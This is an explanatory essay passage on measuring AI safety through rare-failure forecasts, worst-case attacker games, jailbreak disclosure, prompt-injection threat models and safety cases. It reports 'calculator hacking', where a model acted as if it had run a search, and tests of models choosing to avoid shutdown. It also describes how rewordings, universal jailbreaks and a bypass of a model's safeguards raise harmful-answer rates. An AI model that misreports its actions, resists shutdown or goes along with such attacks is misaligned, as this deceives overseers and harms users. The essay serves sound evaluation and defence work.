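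The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other forecasts must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors were tiny in absolute terms, but they would matter to a developer who needs to know whether a request works once in a thousand tries or once in a million.

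Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high, because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test requests, was too low 72% of the time. It relies mostly on ordinary requests, which predicted the worst ones poorly.

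In the smaller experiment with sampled answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also tested the method on misbehaviour that no user had asked for. They gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and then asked it multiple-choice questions on matters such as avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Forecasts matter most when no instructions in the test have yet made the bad choice the more likely one. In those cases the advantage was smaller, with average errors of 0.14 and 0.18.

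### Rare kinds of prompt

The straight line works only if the rarest prompts continue the pattern of the more common ones, and in the one-in-a-million example they don't. A test of 1,000 prompts will miss the dangerous one 999 times out of 1,000, and if every score is zero, the tester has no near misses to extrapolate from.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found a milder version of this problem with real users. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast for 2,050 messages based on 250 was too low by a factor of about 60.

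They attribute such errors partly to rare kinds of input that a small test misses. In one of their experiments, users try to make a model reveal a password, and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. A random test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, in which case a line fitted to the results describes only ordinary attempts. A set of 891 prompts, standing in for real use, has about a 94% chance of containing at least one.

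No forecasting method can fix this if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself until the straight-line forecast predicts its worst failures well, while discouraging changes that would make it riskier. In the password game, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training that barely altered the model cut it by a factor of 3.2.

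A model trained to do well on a risk score might learn to reveal the password later in its reply, beyond the part the score covers. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model, which leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards. That is reassuring for this game, but the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots probably have.

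How much a low forecast matters depends on what the errors cost. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compare ways of scoring estimates of rare events. Let q be the true probability and p the estimate. One existing score, the Itakura–Saito loss, is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, almost five times the loss of 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, which is a problem because some methods often return zero for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu propose a version that stays finite and lets the user choose how much more heavily underestimates are penalized.

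Which estimation method scores best can depend on how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. In tests on very small language models, the researchers' own method usually scored best when the two errors were penalized about equally. A rival method that tends to overestimate could score best when underestimates were penalized much more. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might sensibly prefer the rival, even though its estimates are less accurate on average.

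### Cheaper ways to measure small chances

Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed sentence because sampling answers took too much computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sample answers, which is more realistic, with much less computation. The method alters the model's internal activity so that the model gives harmful answers more readily, samples from this unsafe version, and corrects for the change.

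Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each time the answer appears in samples from the unsafe version, the tester counts it as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, of a failure. In 500 samples it should appear about 250 times, so the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000, the same as the original model's. Direct sampling would most likely have found nothing in 500 tries. In practice, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

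Their results also show that testing one answer per request can miss many harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, with no randomness in its choice of words. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An automatic judge identified the harmful answers. If every answer were safe, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would still mark 63% of requests as having received a harmful answer. The judge can't have been that unreliable on every model, since the figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9%, but small errors could account for part of the 74%.

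Another approach reaches rare failures in stages. If a tester narrows the prompts to the worst tenth at each stage, six stages lead to the worst one in a million. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this idea to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs only the model's replies, so it also works on closed models. However, a program generates the prompts from random numbers, and the results vary substantially with how it does this. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

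*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the answer itself. The method periodically shifts sampling towards half-written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare failure, so it doesn't need an unsafe version of the model.

None of these methods supplies a realistic population of prompts, but OpenAI has one in its records of past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, replays the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations and lets a new model write the next reply. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. One large miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while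 acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

Because the replay estimates failure rates directly, it can't reliably measure very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. They suggest replaying a larger share of risky conversations and correcting for the imbalance afterwards, much as Angell and colleagues do with answers.

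### Why these forecasts are not game values

Jones and colleagues assume that the requests in the test and the requests in use come from the same source, and that the people making harmful requests don't adapt. Their forecast for 100,000 requests therefore applies to someone who sends 100,000 requests of the tested kind and learns nothing from the replies. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt, and leave the effect of this to later work.

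Conditional value at risk, the average failure rate over the worst share s of prompts, comes closer to a game. It equals the failure rate that an attacker could cause by changing the mix of prompts, if no prompt may become more than 1/s times as common. With s at 1 in 100,000, the attacker can raise the dangerous prompt from one in a million to one in ten, which gives a failure rate of 0.1 × 90%, or 9%, as in the table. Without the limit, the attacker would send that prompt every time and succeed 90% of the time.

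Even an attacker with no such limit can choose only prompts that are in the population. A real attacker can also send a string of odd characters that no user has ever typed, but that string has no weight in any average or quantile over the population, however well it works as an attack.

An attacker may only need to reword a request. Angell and colleagues asked another model for 25 plain rewordings of each harmful request, with no jailbreak techniques. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. A forecast can account for rewordings if the tester includes them in the test. Angell and colleagues did this and forecast the worst case accurately, but they split the rewordings at random between the set they tested and the set they forecast, so nearly every request had versions in both. The forecast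 set was also only slightly more than twice the size of the tested set.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried a harder split in the password game. They took the test prompts from the mildest family of attacks and the simulated deployment prompts from the others, and the forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Their training reduced the error about as well as before, but it used samples of the harsher attacks, and a developer can't collect samples of an attack that nobody has invented yet.

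A game value also depends on the defender choosing the best defence, whereas all these measures describe a fixed model. If a developer uses a forecast to find the worst prompts and block them, attackers will look for others, and the developer has to repeat the measurement on the new model.

The same distinction came up earlier in image recognition. Slightly altering a photograph's pixels can change the label a program gives it, and testers used to check only whether any such alteration existed. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) instead estimated the share of alterations that cause an error. It used a version of the staged method that Eshra and colleagues later applied to prompts.

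In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues trained programs to withstand most alterations to their input instead of all of them. On a standard set of small photographs, their program correctly labelled 88.6% of the images under at least 99% of random alterations, but only 0.7% when an attacker chose the alteration. A program trained against chosen alterations scored 82.9% on the random test and 50.0% against the attacker. Of the ten training methods compared, Robey and colleagues' method came first against random alterations and last against the attacker.

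## Which measure suits which threat

An image program that copes with nearly all random alterations but fails against chosen ones would suit a camera that has to work in rain and dust. It would be a poor choice for a camera that people have a reason to fool. A buyer therefore has to think about the threat before choosing a measure, and four questions help:

- Does the threat respond to the defence?
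- Can it retry cheaply?
- Does one success do all the harm?
- Can whoever succeeds pass the method on to others?

### How the answers affect the measure

Suppose a company screens documents with three filters, each of which misses one harmful document in ten. If the misses are independent, one harmful document in 1,000 gets past all three by chance. A fourth filter would make these accidents ten times rarer, or one in 10,000. But if an attacker needs one day per filter to find a trick that defeats it, and can combine the tricks in a single document, the fourth filter adds only a third to his work, raising it from three days to four.

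The game of Go provides a real example of a threat that responds to the defence. The program KataGo plays better than any human. But according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, KataGo lost 97% of its games to a program that researchers had trained specifically to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. KataGo's record against ordinary strong players had not revealed this weakness.

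How easily an attacker can retry depends on the consequences of failing. Someone who forges a will usually gets one attempt, because a bad forgery brings in the police, so the success rate of a single attempt is the right measure. But someone who wants a chatbot's help can often keep trying all evening, so the tester should then report how often attackers succeed within a stated number of attempts.

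The third question is whether each successful attack adds to the harm or the first one does all of it. Suppose 1,000 people each make one attempt, with a 1% chance of success. If every success costs the company $1,000, the expected loss is $10,000, and halving the success rate halves the loss. But if the first success exposes every customer's records, the chance of exposure is above 99.99%, and halving the success rate only lowers it to 99.3%.

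### When an expert posts what worked

The two measures are connected because one attacker's discovery can raise the failure rate. Suppose a chatbot gets a million requests a day, and 100 of them come from people who want help with fraud. On their own, they succeed 2% of the time, so there are two failures a day and the failure rate is 0.0002%. Then an expert finds a universal jailbreak that works 90% of the time and posts it on a forum. If half of the 100 copy it, they get 45 harmful answers, and the other half get one. The failure rate is now 0.0046%, 23 times as high, although the model hasn't changed.

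A red team that found the same jailbreak could have predicted this rise, but no sample of last month's conversations could have. An attack result can therefore be used to forecast the failure rate once the attack spreads. The forecast also requires estimates of how many people will copy the attack and how long the company will take to stop it. In this case, there would be about 130 extra harmful answers if the company fixed the problem after three days, and about 1,300 if it took a month.

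What the finder does with a jailbreak matters too. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from the programs that let outsiders report security flaws. A researcher with no official way to report a jailbreak may be more likely to publish it before the company has a fix.

### Four threats compared

| Threat | Responds to the defence? | Cheap retries? | One success does all the harm? | Others can copy a success? | Most useful measure |
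|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in honest use | Hardly | Not applicable | Rarely | No | Failure rate in real use |
| Many low-effort misusers | Slowly, by copying | A few each | No | Yes, and most rely on this | Success of currently public attacks within a few tries |
| A few determined experts | Yes | Yes, until the company bans them | Sometimes | Yes | Best attack found with a budget above theirs |
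| Prompt injection by third parties | Yes | Yes, on many users at once | No, each victim adds to it | Yes | Best attack found, and the number of users it can reach |

The failure rate is the natural measure for honest errors, because they don't shift to exploit the weakest defence. The tester mostly has to watch for changes in the mix of uses.

A static attack set is a reasonable test of safety against low-effort misusers if it includes the attacks now in circulation. The tester should also allow about as many tries as these people make before giving up, a number the company may be able to estimate from its own logs.

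Averages are of little use when the attackers are determined experts. If five of them attack in a year and one does nearly all the damage, studying the other four attacks reveals very little about how to prevent that damage. The company's red team should therefore have more time and information than the company expects a real attacker to have.

Prompt injection is an attack, though it is easy to misclassify as an error in honest use because the user is usually honest. The attacker can send the same message to many people, so the company should multiply the success rate of the best attack by the number of users it could reach. An attack that works on 10% of assistants and reaches 5,000 users would have 500 victims.

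For a model that may itself act against its overseers, some tests let one team play the model and another run the safeguards.

### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

Governments also have to decide which measure to act on. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government used export powers to bar foreign nationals from using it, because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone and restored access on July 1. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes this as the first use of such powers against an AI model and says the severity of the flaw was still in dispute (CNAS 2026).

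Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor because several weaker models could find the software flaws that Fable 5 had found. According to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), the company also warned that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic benefits from that argument, but the UK's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by late 2025. A regulator who based recalls only on whether a bypass existed would have had to recall all of them.

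Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Its four parts are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can get hold of it. The last two are similar to the questions of whether an attacker can retry with little effort and pass a success on to others.

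The score depends on the date as well as the model. SecurityBrief UK describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in 2021. A jailbroken model that identified the flaw before then would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that identified it today would give them nothing new because ordinary scanning programs can find it.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often than before. The 99% figure is good evidence that the filter works against people who copy the Amazon researchers, but much weaker evidence that it works against an expert who looks for a different technique.

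### How likely a strategic attacker has to be

A defender often doesn't know whether the next problem will be an accident or an attack. In the earlier example, a company has one inspector for two channels, and an unguarded attack costs $10,000 on channel A and $4,000 on channel B. Suppose that, with probability s, the next attack comes from a strategic fraudster who knows how often the inspector guards each channel. Otherwise, it follows the past pattern, with 10% of attacks on A and 90% on B.

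The company is choosing between always guarding B, the best defence against the past pattern, and the game's solution, which guards A with probability 5/7. The expected losses are

always guard B: 1 × (1 − s) + 10 × s = 1 + 9 × s

guard A with probability 5/7: 2.86

These are equal when s is about 21%. The company should trust its records if it thinks a strategic fraudster is less likely than that, and use the 5/7 defence if it thinks one is more likely.

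One possible compromise is to choose between the two defences at random each morning, guarding A on about 36% of days.

| Chance of a strategic fraudster | Always guard B | Coin toss between the two | Guard A with probability 5/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.93 | 2.86 |
| 10% | 1.90 | 2.38 | 2.86 |
| 21% | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 30% | 3.70 | 3.28 | 2.86 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 6.43 | 2.86 |

The compromise is never better than both of the others. While the inspector guards A with a probability below 5/7, the fraudster attacks A. Each extra percentage point on A then reduces losses by 0.10 if there is a fraudster and increases them by 0.026 if there isn't. If the first effect outweighs the second anywhere below 5/7, it does so throughout that range, so the company should choose one end of the range or the other.

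The 21% break-even depends on these numbers. If an unguarded attack on A caused a loss of 20 instead of 10, the break-even would fall to about 7%. Caution is worthwhile at a lower probability of a strategic attacker when relying on the records would leave a more harmful attack unguarded.

With more channels, a defence between the two extremes can be best. Suppose there is a third channel, C, where an unguarded attack costs 6, and past attacks were 5% on A, 80% on B and 15% on C. Always guarding B is best if s is below 21%, and the game's solution, which loses 3.87, is best if s is above about 40%. Between those values, the best defence is to guard A on 40% of days and B on the other 60%. When s is 30%, this loses 3.54, compared with 3.98 for always guarding B. Choosing at random between always guarding B and the game's solution would lose at least 3.87. The intermediate defence does better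 because it protects A, where the fraudster could do the most damage, without using any days to guard C.

Game theorists call the best defence under this kind of belief a restricted Nash response. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it for an opponent who follows a known strategy with probability p and otherwise plays rationally, knowing what the defender believes. In the company's case, p is 1 − s.

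Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced the idea for poker in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). They first built programs that were each designed to exploit one opponent. The program built to exploit PsOpti4 beat it by 137 thousandths of a small bet per hand, but lost to all seven other programs by between 85 and 231. A cautious program, built to approximate the game's solution, beat all seven opponents by between 17 and 123. But it won only 93 per hand against the weakest opponent, while a program built to exploit that opponent won 2,170.

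Restricted responses earned only slightly less against the expected opponent and lost much less in the worst case. Poker has far more possible strategies than the two-channel game, so it leaves more room for a useful compromise. A company defending an AI model probably has more room too, though nobody has worked out its full game. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, also consider purely cautious play too conservative against weak opponents.

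The defender can also update its belief over time. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), a poker program relies more on its model of an opponent as its trust in that model grows. This makes sense over many hands with small stakes, but it is riskier against an opponent who can wait. After a year of ordinary failures, a company may relax just when a patient attacker is ready, and if one success does all the harm, the company won't have a later chance to adjust.

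### Reasons for assuming the worst

A company that can't estimate s may assume the worst. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research argues that people assume the worst for several distinct reasons and often confuse them. Mary Phuong suggested separating reasons to expect a bad outcome from reasons to work on bad cases whether or not they are likely.

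The best reason to expect a bad outcome is that somebody is searching for one. Even if only a tiny share of possible inputs are dangerous, the search will lead to them. To reject this reason, a critic has to show that nobody is searching, that no dangerous inputs exist, or that they are too hard to find.

A search that leads to failures doesn't have to be hostile. One commenter on the essay points out that users of ordinary software push it towards whatever they want, and so reach unusual states far more often than random use would. A spreadsheet user who wants a report to fit on one page may try settings that no tester thought of combining. Honest use can therefore resemble a mild attack, though the user usually stops when the page looks right.

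People may also expect a bad outcome even when nobody is searching for one, because most of the possible outcomes are bad. Shlegeris's example is that training an AI model might accidentally give it harmful aims. Training isn't a search for such a model, so the risk depends on how common harmful models are among those it could produce. If half were safe, there would be a 50% chance of getting a safe one. Showing that a harmful model is possible therefore proves very little here, though it would be alarming if an opponent could choose the model. Shlegeris had missed this distinction between accidental outcomes and those an opponent chooses.

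Another possibility is that many things have to go right. If a hundred independent problems each have a 1% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. A commenter who had worked at a mortgage company describes a product that relied on a dozen outside services, each of which worked at least 95% of the time. If each had worked exactly 95% of the time, independently, all twelve would have worked at once only 54% of the time. But this argument depends on the actual rates. If the hundred problems each had a 0.01% chance of causing a failure, the chance of any failure would be only about 1%.

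Shlegeris also mentions the planning fallacy, people's general tendency to be too optimistic about their plans. That is a reason to add a margin to an estimate, but not to replace the estimate with the worst case.

Assuming the worst case can also save effort. Cryptographers usually assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know this is rarely true. A method that keeps messages private under that assumption also keeps them private when eavesdropping is less common, so nobody has to estimate how common it is. One commenter adds that worst-case problems are often simpler to analyse than average-case ones.

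Another commenter, who wrote a doctoral thesis about such assumptions, objects that they usually make machine learning problems impossible, because no program can predict well in every conceivable world. He also doubted that the techniques then available could make language models fully resistant to attack, and later tests have so far supported him. Other commenters distinguish finding the best worst-case result from finding an acceptable one. In the two-channel game, a company can easily calculate that the best it can guarantee is a loss of 2.86. If it must keep its losses to 2 or less, the calculation doesn't give it a way to do so, and it needs a second inspector or a different business.

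Shlegeris's last reason is that a little more progress helps most when the chance of catastrophe is near 50%. Suppose the chance of avoiding a catastrophe follows an S-shaped logistic curve as people make progress. If P is the present chance of catastrophe, a small amount of progress reduces it in proportion to P × (1 − P). That product is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%, so the same work reduces the risk about 25 times as much at 50%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should therefore work on situations worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it almost certain should work on situations better than they expect. One commenter replies that if everyone is already working on the cases near 50%, a newcomer may do more good elsewhere.

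Safety should be measured by what the best attacker could do only if something is searching for ways to make the system fail. If the concern is that bad outcomes are common, or that many things have to go right, safety should be measured by the failure rate.

### Both measures in one estimate of harm

Even when a search is likely, a developer has to know how much harm it would do. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer could combine the two measures to work this out. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a developer can argue either that a model isn't capable of serious harm or that its safeguards are good enough. Clymer and colleagues make the second kind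 of argument for a hypothetical model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm.

Their estimate of the yearly risk is

risk = a × H × Σ f(t) × p(t)

where a is the number of serious attempts a year, H is the harm from a success, f(t) is the share of attempts on which someone spends time t, and p(t) is the chance that such an attempt succeeds. (They write it as an integral and use other letters for some of these quantities.) The sum has the same form as the failure rate, with f as the population and p as the chance of failure. The difference is that p comes largely from a test in which skilled people try to defeat the safeguards.

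In that test, each member of a red team records how many harmful requests the model has fulfilled over time. Clymer and colleagues would pay red-teamers for success, let them use anything a real novice could use, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer. Banning red-teamers' accounts would interrupt their work, so the test leaves the accounts open and adds the time they would have lost to a ban, as measured by a separate team.

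The developer then adds the time spent defeating the safeguards to the time the harmful project would take anyway. Suppose each day of work on the project requires another day to get past the safeguards. Someone who spends 180 days in total then has the same chance of success as someone who spends 90 days with an unprotected model. The numbers in the table are invented and assume 100 attempts a year.

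| Time each person will spend | Attempts | Success with no AI model | Success with an unprotected model | Success with a protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 90 days | 25 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 180 days | 5 | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.52 | 2.55 | 0.96 |

The protected model adds 0.44 successes a year to the 0.52 that would happen anyway. At $10 million each, that is $4.4 million, compared with $20.3 million for the unprotected model. (The published formula for the case with no AI model contains the success curve for the unprotected one. This must be a misprint, since it would make the protected model appear to prevent 1.59 successes a year.)

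More than half of the added harm comes from the people who will spend 90 days. The most persistent people add the least, because there are few of them and they would do fairly well without the model. A developer who considered only the worst attacker would therefore have focused on this group. With a different distribution of effort, the most persistent people could easily add the most harm, so the developer has to estimate f as well as p.

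If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the protected model becomes as harmful as the unprotected one, and the added harm rises from $4.4 million to $20.3 million a year. The harm takes time to rise because serious attempts last for weeks or months. In one of Clymer and colleagues' simulations, the risk crossed the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer who promised to respond within a month would have been quick enough.

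That simulation assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more people. If attempts doubled, the added harm in the table's example would reach $45.8 million. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can choose values that make the estimate err on the side of caution. They also warn that too much caution would raise false alarms. Their method is hardest to use when a few requests can do great harm, because the developer has no time to react.

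The inputs a and H come largely from expert judgment, so they have the same problems that critics found in estimates of the probability of terrorist attacks. Comparing each model with what attackers could do without it raises another difficulty. Suppose two companies offer the same unprotected model, and attackers can use either. Each company can truthfully report that its model adds nothing, because attackers would otherwise use the other one, but together the two models add 2.03 successes a year.

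### A specimen report

The table shows how a company might report on a hypothetical assistant that sorts email and sends files for its users, who give it two million tasks a month.

| | Ordinary use | Attack by a third party |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | The assistant sends a file to the wrong person | The assistant sends a stranger a private file |
| What the testers did | Checked 20,000 tasks sampled at random from May's use, at most one per user | Gave four experts 80 hours in total to find an attack, then tried it once on each of 50 new mailboxes |
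| Result | 12 failures, a failure rate of 0.06% | Public attacks: 0 of 50. Best attack after 8 hours: 2 of 50. Best attack after 80 hours: 23 of 50 |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 0.03% to 0.10% | A better team might do more with the same time, so each result is a minimum for that budget |
| Assumptions about the population or attacker | Later tasks resemble May's | The attacker knows the design, can practise on his own account and can't see users' mail |
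| Known weakness of the test | The judges missed 2 of 20 failures planted as a check, so the true rate may be nearer 0.07% | Nobody was watching for attacks, as the company's security staff normally would |
| When to repeat it | Every month, and after each update | After each update, and whenever somebody publishes a new attack |

The company could then estimate the cost. At $20 per misdirected file, ordinary errors cost $288,000 a year. For attacks, suppose the company expects twelve people a year to spend 8 hours each on an attack and one to spend 80. If each attacker sends a message to 1,000 users and each stolen file costs the company $500, the twelve would cost it $240,000 and the one $230,000, or $470,000 in total.

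If the more persistent attacker published his method and all twelve others copied it, the yearly loss from attacks would rise to about $3 million. If the company closed the hole within a month, only about one of the twelve would have time to use it, and the extra loss would be about $210,000. The number of attackers is the least certain input, and a buyer who expects fifty rather than thirteen can recalculate the loss with that number.
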